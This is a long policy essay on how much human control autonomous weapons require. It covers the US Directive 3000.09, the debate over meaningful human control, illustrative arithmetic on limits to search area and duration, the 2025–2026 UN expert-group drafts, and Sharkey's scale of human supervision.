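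The exemption for defensive systems avoids the problem of the 40 incoming missiles, since no one has to approve each shot. It probably also covers Patriot, which has some of the best-documented mistaken engagements. If so, Patriot would not need senior review, although the general requirements for testing and training would still apply.

An exempt or approved weapon may need a new review if its software, targets, missions or surroundings become substantially different from what officials approved. Commanders also need approval to use an exempt weapon outside its exemption, for instance by using an anti-rocket gun against people.

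### What the officials must verify

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design gives commanders and operators what they need to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its controls, doctrine and training allow it |
| Time, area and bystanders | The weapon should finish within the intended limits, or stop or ask; the design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | No separate item |
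| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon in such conditions, and programmers can correct it quickly |
| Operators | No separate item | Training explains the weapon's limitations, and trained operators can readily understand the controls |
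| AI | Plans exist for following the department's AI principles | The use of AI will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The first review mostly examines designs and plans, and the second examines evidence. Tests before 2003 had shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft, but no one changed the crews' training. A review like the second might have helped, because officials who must verify that operators understand a weapon's limitations have a reason to ask about such results. The directive, however, sets no maximum rate of mistaken attacks and no minimum time for an operator to decide. It leaves any thresholds for risk and reliability to later work under the research and engineering office.

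In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. A waiver can remove both rounds of approval and the checks in the table. The design standard and the law of war still apply, but the senior officials no longer have to confirm that the weapon complies with them. The directive doesn't define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require anyone to publish it.

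### Why people think it requires a human in the loop

The directive does not contain the phrase "human in the loop," although people often describe it as requiring one, as Human Rights Watch did in 2013. Its definition of an autonomous weapon covers systems whether or not an operator can override them, so officials could approve a weapon that nobody can stop after launch.

Remarks by American officials, several of them collected in *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), have made the error more likely. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against small drones, told reporters that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop." The department's account of the briefing attributed this requirement to the rules of engagement, which are separate from the directive. In 2024 the department's chief AI officer, Craig Martell, doubted that a human could still be in the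 loop for every autonomous decision.

Some leaders in the department also read the directive as stricter than it is. According to Lawfare, they saw the extra review as a bureaucratic barrier to developing autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, called a broad rewrite unnecessary but recommended updating outdated job titles and defining new terms. The revision kept the basic approach and added a flow chart for determining whether a weapon needs senior review.

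### Judgement instead of control

In its 2018 working paper on human-machine interaction, the United States defended its use of "judgment" rather than "control". It argued that an operator can have full control of a weapon but exercise little judgment, for instance by reflexively pressing a button to approve whatever the machine recommends. A commander can also exercise judgment over a homing missile that nobody steers after launch. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, quoted by DiNapoli, the United States said the key issue was ensuring that machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. It argued that militaries can do this through practical steps during design, development and deployment.

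The evidence on automation bias supports the first half of this argument. On 2 April 2003, the officer in control of the Patriot launchers released a missile without knowing it. A standard based on judgement at least makes reviewers consider whether the operator is able to make a decision.

But the argument targets a narrow idea of control, which, as DiNapoli points out, the 2018 paper repeatedly describes as "manual control". Article 36 had already rejected control that consists only of pressing a button, so the two sides disagree less about manual control than their wording suggests. The directive even uses the word "control" in its own definitions. A weapon with automated functions counts as semi-autonomous only if "operator control is retained" over the selection of targets.

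The main disagreement is about when a person has to exercise judgment. Under the American standard, officials could decide that a commander's judgment at launch is enough for a munition that searches a wide area for hours, even though nobody knows what it will strike. They could also decide that it is not, because the word "appropriate" allows both answers and the directive gives no method for choosing between them.

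### Undefined terms and unpublished decisions

Human Rights Watch (2023) granted that the revised directive showed the department was serious about having policies and processes, but judged it an inadequate response to the dangers. The group objected that the department can grant waivers in secret and that "appropriate" has no definition. The directive's glossary defines terms such as "failure", "fielding" and "operator", but not "human judgment" or its appropriate levels. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, which worked on the same review, warned that the directive could make it easier to develop autonomous weapons instead of controlling them adequately.

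An undefined term is not necessarily a serious fault, as Crootof argued about meaningful human control. A fixed definition of appropriate judgement would also bring back the problems of a fixed-control rule. Lawyers can gradually work out what a vague term means if they can see how others have applied it. This is much harder with the directive, because the department decides what "appropriate" means for each weapon and does not announce its decisions. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about the review process, a spokesperson said the department could not comment on it for any particular weapon.

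Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the officials have ever refused a weapon. A refusal would be good evidence that the review has some force. The department could publish the number of reviews, refusals and waivers each year, perhaps with a rough category for each weapon, without revealing how the weapons work. That would answer much of the complaint about secrecy while leaving the standard flexible.

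A report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, provides limited evidence of how the department applies its own AI guidelines. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the GAO surveyed officials from ten military AI projects, some designed to identify targets. Four of the ten said their project's requirements did not match the department's tenets for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach the tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

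Some of these projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons, so the survey does not show that anyone broke the directive. But before fielding an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, officials must verify that a monitoring regime is in place and that the use of AI will follow the department's principles. This may be difficult if developers do not know who will monitor the systems and have few experts to ask.

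### DiNapoli's case for meaningful human control

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the department should stop talking about loops and adopt meaningful human control, the standard that American diplomats have resisted at the United Nations. One reason is that a loop's boundaries depend on how the task is defined. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the task is driving the car, but on the loop if the task is only keeping a safe distance. The same uncertainty arises when a fighter pilot gives general instructions to an uncrewed aircraft flying alongside.

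The label also sets no minimum standard for the human role, so an inattentive operator can count as being in the loop. It also encourages investigators to blame the operator. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. The Navy attributed the accident to the crew's mistakes, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made those mistakes more likely. DiNapoli's last objection is that people who use loop language start from the machine and then find a place for the human, when people should be directing the machine.

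DiNapoli proposes that control is generally meaningful if "a human maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes." People can exercise control as designers and testers, as operators or as supervisors, and less involvement in one role requires more in another. After years of teaching, a father may trust his own four-year-old to stop at the edge of a road, but take hold of a neighbour's child. Similarly, a commander can give a thoroughly tested weapon more freedom. DiNapoli believes that even the C-RAM gun in fully automatic mode can be under meaningful human control, because engineers have already determined what it will treat as a threat.

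This definition is more useful than a count of the people in the loop, but it does not specify how much a person must understand or how strongly they must be able to shape the result. DiNapoli criticises loop language for the same lack of a threshold, yet prefers it here and compares the definition to the "reasonable person" standard in negligence law. Judges, however, have worked out what that standard requires through published decisions over many years, whereas the department's weapon reviews are not public.

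More human judgment in one role also can't always make up for less in another. Tests can show that software recognises a type of radar, but they can't show that a family has camped beside a particular one. Supervision may not solve this problem. In DiNapoli's example of a drone swarm, the supervisor learns that some drones have acted against the plan and corrects the rest, but those drones may already have struck the wrong people.

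In one of DiNapoli's own examples, an autonomous Reaper drone follows enemy fighters through a city and fires when they reach a quieter street. The strike is lawful but kills several civilians, while a strike one block later would have killed none. DiNapoli thinks a person might have chosen to wait. Yet the definition does not require anyone to be watching at that moment if designers and testers have done enough beforehand. A programmer could also have instructed the drone to wait, in which case the example shows a need for better instructions rather than a person at the controls.

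DiNapoli's most practical point is that the directive does not cover software that helps choose targets. At a military demonstration in 2020, TITAN combined data from many sources, Prometheus used it to find threats and generate target coordinates, and FIRESTORM matched the targets with weapons. The directive applies to none of these systems because they are not weapon systems. If an operator accepts one of their recommendations and launches a semi-autonomous missile, the missile is also exempt from senior review, because an operator selected the target. Software could then do nearly all the work of choosing a target without any senior review, and the only human step might be the reflexive approval that the United States itself considers inadequate. DiNapoli would apply meaningful human control to the development of targets as well as to the weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* suggests closing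 much the same gap by treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system.

### New doctrine and an order to rewrite the directive

In an unannounced April 2026 revision of its targeting doctrine, the Pentagon foresees AI initiating actions while people monitor it. A new chapter on the future adds that the speed of war and the progress of rivals "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems," according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI but doesn't supply them. The chapter describes possible future systems, and the reported passages neither authorise a weapon nor replace the review under Directive 3000.09.

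The doctrine also illustrates DiNapoli's complaint about loops. It describes current practice as "human in the loop", which it defines as a human initiating actions. By that definition, an operator who launches six munitions to search for radars is in the loop, even if nobody approves any of the radars as targets. By the definition most people in the debate use, the same operator is out of the loop or, at best, on it.

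On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of defense (also called the secretary of war) 90 days to issue it and required a review every year after that. The update must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's wider policy, which combines faster adoption of AI with testing and accountability. The order does not mention human judgement over the use of force. It does require AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed." A supervisor who can correct a weapon only after it strikes might meet that definition, as would one who can stop it beforehand.

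The memorandum also bars companies from keeping the ability to disable or restrict AI systems that the military depends on. Earlier in the year Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had sought assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon rejected those limits on 27 February, as Human Rights Watch recounted in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). It also designated the company a supply-chain risk, and federal courts have since disagreed with one another about that designation.

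Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, questioned the 90-day schedule in a letter to the defense secretary on 12 June. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that he asked whether anyone had analysed how weaker safeguards might lead to attacks on American or allied troops. He also warned that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause such an attack, hoping the host country would then expel American forces. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the directive's definitions without replacing them.

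The deadline was 3 September. The department had not published a new directive by late September, and no report of one had appeared by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version. Meanwhile, the department has gone ahead with a new command for autonomous warfare. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described the command's next steps.

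Yearly reviews could keep the directive from falling behind the technology, as it had by 2022. They also give each administration a regular chance to have the department change what "appropriate" means in practice without a vote in Congress. Congress could instead write some requirements into law. The Institute for Law & AI noted that drafts of the defence act for 2027 contain provisions on autonomous weapons policy. If the law required the department to report every review and waiver to Congress, officials would still decide how much judgement each weapon needs, but they would have to defend those decisions to legislators.

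## Control through limits on targets, area and duration

Directive 3000.09 requires an autonomous weapon to finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request instructions. Other proposals make such limits the main form of control. Before launch, a person decides what the weapon may attack, where, for how long and how many times, and keeps the limits tight enough to foresee the results. This control is indirect, whereas direct control means approving or stopping attacks while the weapon selects and engages its targets.

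### Predicting what the weapon will do

*Key elements of meaningful human control*, Article 36's paper for the UN experts' meeting of April 2016, named four elements. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent enough for its ordinary users to understand. Those users need accurate information about the outcome they want, the weapon and the surroundings. Someone must judge and act while that information is still accurate, and it must be possible to intervene in time. The commander and the wider system that produces and maintains the weapon must both be accountable.

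The case for limits comes from the second element. To predict an outcome, a commander has to understand the place as well as the weapon. Article 36 reasoned that in any given environment, a larger area and longer independent operation make prediction harder and so reduce control. Comparing areas by size only works if they are similarly complex, since a commander may understand a large stretch of sea better than a small piece of land. Duration matters because people and vehicles enter and leave the area, and because the commander's aim may change after launch. A weapon that operates for a long time may therefore need a way for someone to stop it, while one that runs for two minutes may not.

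In 2013 Article 36 had rejected parameters set beforehand as insufficient by themselves. It later changed its mind only in part, and still held that a weapon may not go from one attack to the next without a new human legal judgement. But it feared that autonomy would gradually enlarge what armies count as one attack. If a week-long search of a province counts as a single attack, a lawyer can find it acceptable on balance even though it includes strikes that would be unlawful on their own. Article 36 doubted that national weapon reviews could prevent this, because the weapons under review would themselves loosen the legal terms that reviewers apply.

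Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, apply the same four elements in three layers, before, during and after the fighting. Before the fighting, engineers design weapons to be predictable and to fail without catastrophe. They also have to explain where each weapon can be used, because one that behaves predictably in a desert may not do so in a town. During the fighting, a commander weighs what the weapon will probably do in a specific place against the risk of unwanted results. This has to happen at the tactical level, so a general does not control individual attacks just by ordering the campaign.

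After the fighting, someone has to be held accountable for what went wrong. Roff and Moyes would treat the weapon as a tool, so that existing law on commanders applies, and possibly add strict liability or dereliction of duty. Roff has compared advanced autonomous weapons to the marine mammals that navies use to find mines, whose handlers can be at fault for training an animal badly. The threat of punishment gives a commander a reason to make the prediction carefully, but it cannot call back a munition once launched. This is why Roff and Moyes say that the need for control over attacks drives the other two layers.

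They were more permissive about intervention than most campaigners. It could come from "another system, process, or human", and "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days. An automatic cut-off that disables a munition when it crosses a boundary would therefore count. No person can act in picoseconds, so for very fast weapons people contribute by setting the boundary in advance.

### Limits on what the weapon may attack

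The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, as well as those that target people directly. For all other autonomous weapons, the treaty would limit the types of target and the duration, scale and geographic scope of operation.

According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), autonomous weapons should attack only "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. These remain military objectives, whereas other objects, like the borrowed truck in the earlier example, are lawful targets only because of their use, purpose or location, and may have become civilian again by the time a weapon finds them.

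The ban on targeting people rests on similar reasoning. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of hitting civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A smaller search area would help little, because a soldier anywhere inside it can surrender in a second. The ICRC also expects such weapons, once they exist, to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

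A legal limit on targets has to be translated into a target profile, a pattern that the weapon's sensors can measure. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) proposes rules on the profiles themselves, because operators rely on them to understand what the weapon will do. An order to attack "only military radars" is a good legal limit, but if the profile is a band of radio frequencies that some fishing boats also use, the weapon can attack a fishing boat even when it applies the profile exactly.

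Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, drew on existing definitions to build a framework that a commander could use. It starts with awareness, meaning knowledge of the weapon and of the situation on the ground. The commander uses this knowledge for "weaponeering", matching a weapon to a target, and for "context control", managing the conditions in which the weapon operates. Awareness and context control allow the commander to predict the result, and accountability depends on the earlier steps.

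Suppose test results show a commander that the radar-hunting munitions from the earlier examples misidentify a certain weather radar as the enemy's. The commander can choose a different munition or redraw the search area to exclude the airport where that radar stands. A commander who does neither will find it hard to argue that a strike on the airport was unforeseeable.

Kwik lists automation bias among the ways awareness fails, along with ignorance of the system and of the surroundings. Moving control to an earlier stage therefore does not remove the automation bias that affected the Patriot crews. A planner may trust the manufacturer's error rate as readily as an operator trusts a symbol on a screen, although the planner has time to ask where the figure came from.

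### How much a smaller area helps

Some invented numbers show what limits can do. A drone with several small missiles searches 100 square kilometres for a type of mobile radar. Each square kilometre contains on average 0.5 lookalikes, for instance lorries carrying generators, and the drone's software mistakes 2 percent of them for radars. The expected number of mistaken strikes is

area × lookalikes per square kilometre × error rate = 100 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 1

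If the commander reduces the area to 10 square kilometres, the expected number of mistakes falls to 0.1 with the same software. If the large and small areas contain exactly 50 and 5 lookalikes, and the software classifies each one independently, the chance of at least one mistake is about 64 percent in the large area and 10 percent in the small one.

So far, nothing has moved and the drone has looked at everything once. The next case adds 0.25 new lookalikes per square kilometre every hour, and the drone checks each of these once too.

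| Search area | One immediate sweep | One hour | Four hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 square kilometres | 1 mistake expected | 1.5 | 3 |
| 10 square kilometres | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.3 |

A longer search can produce more misidentifications even if no lorry moves. If the drone checked each of the original 50 lookalikes ten times, with an independent 2 percent chance of error each time, it would misidentify about nine of them at least once. Real errors are less independent, since a lorry that the software judged correctly will probably look much the same on the next pass. A time limit also keeps the commander's information from becoming outdated. Human Rights Watch demands control at the time of attack partly for this reason.

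A cap on engagements limits the total damage if something has gone badly wrong, for example if the software is much worse than the tests suggested, but on average it doesn't change the proportion of strikes that are mistaken. Suppose the area contains six real radars and one lorry that the software takes for a radar, and the drone comes across the seven in random order. Without a cap, it destroys all of them. With a cap of two strikes, the chance that it hits the lorry falls to two in seven, or 29 percent, but it also destroys fewer than two radars on average. The cap doesn't protect the lorry at all if the radars have left and the lorry is the only match in the area.

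Reducing the area has a similar weakness. If the six radars are spread evenly, a tenth of the area contains on average 0.6 radars and 0.1 mistakes, the same ratio as in the whole area. To find all six, the commander would have to search ten small areas in turn and should expect one mistake overall. The smaller area improves the ratio only when the commander has good reason to think the radars are in it. The most useful effect of a tight limit may be that an army that wants to destroy six radars in 10 square kilometres first has to find out roughly where they are. Ten separate searches would also mean ten legal assessments, each with fresher information than a single one at the start.

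The shape of the area can matter more than its size. If 40 of the 50 lookalikes are in a town covering 5 square kilometres, excluding the town leaves 95 square kilometres with ten lookalikes, and the expected number of mistakes falls to 0.2. That is nearly as large a reduction as giving up nine tenths of the original area would achieve. A treaty that limited only the number of square kilometres would not take the area's shape into account.

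### What the sum leaves out

The calculation treats every mistake as equal, whether the weapon hits an empty lorry or one full of people. It also ignores harm from strikes on correctly identified targets. If the software correctly identifies a radar beside a block of flats, the strike counts as a success, even though it may be disproportionate.

The error rate is the least reliable of the three numbers. Testers can measure it on a range with whatever lorries are available, but an enemy has good reason to build decoys or park radars among similar vehicles. Errors may also cluster. If the software fails on one model of bus, it may fail on all 20 buses in a depot, so an expected value of 0.1 is compatible with a small chance of a massacre. A cap on engagements is most valuable when errors cluster in this way.

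Numerical limits can achieve little by themselves, as shown by the Russian drone that reportedly killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. The drone could strike only once, and it presumably searched a small area for a short time, but if the investigators are right, someone had sent it to a civilian site in a city. A rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature would have prohibited this attack, though existing law on distinction probably already did.

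### The measures in the December 2025 draft

The GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 includes much of this model. Its third part, Box III, first prohibits states from using autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause superfluous injury or otherwise cannot comply with IHL. States also may not use an autonomous weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires in the circumstances. A commander who does not know how many lookalikes are in the area could hardly meet that condition. States also must not manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot comply with IHL, with narrow exceptions for training and countermeasures.

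Box III then calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists five measures (A to E) that states "should" take. The words "inter alia" mean that the list is not exhaustive.

Measure A puts the weapon under a responsible chain of command. A human must assess the legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. The measure also requires due regard for ethics, but does not require anyone to examine each target, so a commander could make the whole assessment before launch.

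Measure B, the central measure in the model, requires those responsible to be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by restricting the types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements. It sets no numerical limits, so searches of 10 and 10,000 square kilometres both count as geographically limited. Only the requirement to anticipate the effects distinguishes them.

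Measure C stops the weapon from significantly modifying its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. If a drone learned in flight that fuel lorries often accompany radars and began attacking the lorries, the commander's prediction would no longer apply. The word "significantly" allows minor adjustments, though a long series of them could take the weapon far from its original instructions.

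Measure D requires that people can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that the weapon can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "or", a munition without a communication link can comply if it disables itself when its search time runs out. The measure is therefore workable under jamming, but it does not require that anyone be able to call off a strike.

Measure E confines the weapon to a defined perimeter and to "military objects", to make harm to civilians less likely. The ICRC cites it as an earlier version of its own rule limiting targets to objects that are military objectives by nature, though the draft's wording is looser than the ICRC's.

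An army could satisfy all five measures without a human in the loop. The six radar-hunting munitions could search by themselves, with no link, if a commander had assessed the attack, set the limits and made sure the munitions would disable themselves afterwards. Gubrud and Altmann's treaty would forbid this. The December draft relies mostly on people making a good prediction before launch, though it also tells states to take measures against automation bias.

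### Whether control has to be direct

At consultations in May 2025, Australia, Brazil, France and Germany said that complying with the law does not always require direct control. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the term "context-appropriate human judgement and control", even though it allows for indirect control.

Their opposition makes more sense if the real dispute was about the legal status of control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the United Kingdom granted an American point that IHL does not deliberately require human control. The United Kingdom replied that control is still essential for compliance, because people must be able to make informed judgements about a weapon and control its effects. Brazil thought the term an elegant way to say that the control needed varies with the weapon, the environment and the mission. The United States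 saw control as one possible way to obey the law. If a treaty required control, a state could break the treaty by using a weapon without enough of it, even if every strike was otherwise lawful.

The argument resumed in Geneva in September 2026, as transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The chair proposed a new wording, "control and human judgement". Israel welcomed it because the old word order might suggest that someone has to control the system continuously. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate it. Portugal objected that control must be inherently human. The United Kingdom replied that human mechanisms are only one of several kinds of control, but that the judgement that applies the law must remain human.

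The ICRC took a position between these. It agreed that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but said that it does require people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of each attack. The ICRC argued that this is not a new standard, because existing rules already require users to anticipate, direct and limit what their weapons do. This is a persuasive reading of the rule against indiscriminate attacks, but it doesn't settle how precisely a commander must anticipate the effects. Singapore reminded the meeting that the law does not require perfect prediction.

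Singapore also objected to a proposed edit under which people would remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. It argued that in air defence, for example, nobody can intervene meaningfully when a threat arrives within seconds. Bangladesh had the opposite concern, that the words "directly or indirectly" would let human involvement become remote or procedural.

States also disagreed about whether the measures were compulsory. The ICRC said that all of them are required for every autonomous weapon, though the details vary, and pointed out that they are already very general and set no maximum area or time. Canada did not regard them as existing obligations or as measures that must all be applied together. If Canada is right, a state could choose a time limit and leave the area open. The choice between limits can make a great difference. In the invented example, a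 one-hour search of 100 square kilometres produces five times as many expected mistakes as a four-hour search of 10.

### What the September 2026 report kept and lost

The text went through several more versions. The UN disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) lists another rolling text from June, a draft report circulated on 7 July and a revised draft of 3 September. The final report is document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

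On 1 September, Human Rights Watch urged states to adopt the July draft or something stronger (*Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). The draft still contained the chain of command, restrictions on scale, target type, time, space and number of engagements, a rule that only a human may change the target and mission parameters, and a means of deactivation. It no longer limited targets to military objectives by nature, a restriction the ICRC wanted back. The chair's new suggestions then also dropped the restriction on the number of engagements, which Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked to restore.

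The chair presented the revised draft on 3 September. In another transcript titled *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026), the chair explained why the draft no longer included the paragraph on manufacturing and transfer. Some states would not accept "shall", which sounds like a treaty, while "should" might weaken their existing obligations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. Switzerland called the remaining text the minimum basis for moving forward, and the United States wanted more work on how it stated the law.

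More cuts followed before the group adopted the report the next day. The table compares the adopted report with the December draft, using accounts of the final text from Human Rights Watch and the chair.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | By the adoption of the September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Main standard | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Control and human judgement |
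| Applicable law | International law, in particular IHL | Only IHL, according to Human Rights Watch; international law applicable in armed conflict, according to the chair |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | No reference |
| Design and development | Must take the prohibitions and measures into account | No reference |
| Manufacture and transfer of unlawful weapons | States must refrain | Paragraph deleted on 3 September |
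| Type of target | Military objects | Restriction gone by July |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Not mentioned by name | In the July draft, but not in the final report |

The July draft required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The December text had not required this in those words, and the final report dropped the requirement. This matters for control through limits because any prediction of a weapon's effects depends on the error rate behind it. An army can restrict a weapon to a very small search area and still have little idea what it will do there. According to the chair, the final report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, which partly overlaps with the dropped requirement but is less precise.

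IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), relaying a Washington Post report, said that the United States and Russia had also forced the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. The December draft did not require human review of individual targets. Its closest provision was measure A, which had a human assess the legal obligations and the effects of the weapon's selection function. Human Rights Watch described the July version in similarly general terms and did not list a review of targets among the final text's losses. If the newspaper meant measure A, removing it weakened human judgement over the attack as a whole but did not abolish a duty to check each target. Such a duty would have made the text an approval rule, which the states that accepted indirect control had not asked for.

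Turkey's statement for the record, hours before the adoption, ruled out a duty of constant direct control, which was hardly controversial after the ICRC's remarks. In the United Nations transcript, Turkey also accepts the report on the basis that "control" and "human judgement" create no legal standards beyond existing IHL. No delegation asked to respond before the chair suspended the meeting. Turkey's reading repeats the dispute of May 2025 and could let a state treat the paragraph on control as a description of what it already does.

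Turkey added that paragraph 36D does not prevent autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters a human has already authorised. This suggests a version of the December draft's measure C survived. Self-protection could mean evasive flying or firing at whatever threatens the weapon. If it includes firing, the commander would be authorising attacks on objects that nobody can list beforehand.

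### The mandate of November 2026

The group recommended that the convention's Seventh Review Conference endorse its elements and decide by consensus on future work. Support for negotiating a binding treaty had grown by then. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, but a majority is not enough under the consensus rule. Austria told the United Nations preparatory meeting in September that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, and that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would resolve nothing.

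The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (Anews, 2026) reports that the group of experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol to the convention. The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding text was still possible.

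The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a treaty immediately, which 163 states had called for in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. It again urged states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest.

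## Rules that set a different level of control for each situation

The text that the UN's group of experts adopted in September 2026 leaves each army to work out how much control the circumstances require. A treaty could instead set a firm rule for each of several situations, requiring more human control for an attack in a town, for example, than for the defence of a ship. *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019) sets out a detailed proposal of this kind, based on a scale of human supervision devised by Noel Sharkey, one of ICRAC's founders.

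### Sharkey's five levels

Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, adapted the scale from research on how people supervise machines.

| Level | What the program does | What the operator does | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not select targets | Deliberates about a target, then starts the attack | Ideal |
| 2 | Lists possible targets | Assesses them and chooses which to attack | Acceptable if the operator really deliberates |
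| 3 | Selects a target | Approves or refuses it before the attack | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Selects a target and attacks unless someone objects | Has a limited time to veto | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Selects a target and attacks | Nothing after activation | Unacceptable |

A human is in the loop at the first three levels, on the loop at level 4 and out of it at level 5. Sharkey accepts only two of the three levels that count as "in the loop", and considers an ordinary approval rule too weak because it requires only level 3.

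The verdicts rest on a distinction in psychology between fast, automatic reasoning and slow deliberation, which stress and time pressure easily disrupt. People who reason automatically settle ambiguous cases without looking for alternatives or considering what evidence is missing. They may mistake muck rakes being loaded onto a truck for rifles, or take a man shooting at a wolf to protect his goats for a fighter because they haven't checked his surroundings. Sharkey argues that operators who only approve a computer's proposal tend to reason automatically, and cites an experiment by M. L. Cummings in which people supervised Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators working at level 3 were significantly less accurate.

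Levels 2 and 3 differ less than the verdicts on them suggest, because the number of options on the screen doesn't reliably show whether the operator deliberated. Sharkey warns that operators may accept the top entry of a ranked list, and a list with only one entry is effectively level 3. A program that recommends many names, as Lavender did in Gaza, could count as level 2 even if officers spent only twenty seconds on each one, a figure that is disputed.

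Sharkey objects that at level 4 an attack goes ahead unless a person intervenes, which reverses the law's presumptions in favour of civilians. Sharkey gives the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as an example, but the second shootdown fits badly because the officer released that missile without knowing it. The guidelines make no exception for missile defence, so if they became law, they would forbid the automatic modes of Patriot and Iron Dome.

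### From purposes to rules

Amoroso and Tamburrini kept the scale but rejected some of the judgments based on it. They took three common objections to autonomous weapons and derived from each a task that a human must do.

Autonomous weapons may break the laws of war, so a person must act as a fail-safe and stop a malfunction from leading to an attack on civilians or causing excessive harm. Human control must also keep someone in a position to answer for the attack, so that there is no accountability gap. Respect for human dignity requires a moral agent to make decisions about people's lives, bodies and property, even when those people are enemy soldiers.

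Any rule on control has to secure all three, and Amoroso and Tamburrini used this test to reject two simpler solutions. The first was the "wider loop" that the Dutch government had favoured, in which commanders exercise control while planning. That may be enough when they already know where the target is. But if a munition circles for hours looking for targets, the state still owes civilians a duty of care and has no way to influence what happens to them. The second was one strict protocol for every weapon, which would ban anti-missile systems that might pass the test under milder control.

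They also set conditions on the quality of control. Operators need training in the weapon's limits, understandable information about how it processes data, and an explanation of why it proposes an action or is about to take one. These conditions could exclude more weapons than the levels of control do. They judged in 2019 that deep neural networks mostly could not meet these conditions, and they considered weapons that fail them incompatible with meaningful control. A drone that uses such a network to recognise vehicles might therefore be unacceptable even if a person approved every target.

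Amoroso and Tamburrini's default is level 1 or 2 for all weapons. States may allow less human control only through internationally agreed exceptions for particular types and models of weapon and particular uses. A new weapon that no one foresaw when drafting the treaty would therefore fall under the strict rule automatically. The ICRC's proposal, in contrast, would by default permit an autonomous weapon that falls outside its bans and stays within its limits on area, duration and targets.

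Each exception takes the form of an if-then rule. The "if" part describes three things:

- **What** the mission is: defensive or offensive, against a target chosen beforehand or one that turns up, and against people, crewed vehicles or unoccupied objects.
- **Where** it takes place, and above all whether civilians, friendly forces or the enemy's own autonomous systems are present.
- **How** the weapon works, including whether it loiters, learns or operates in a swarm.

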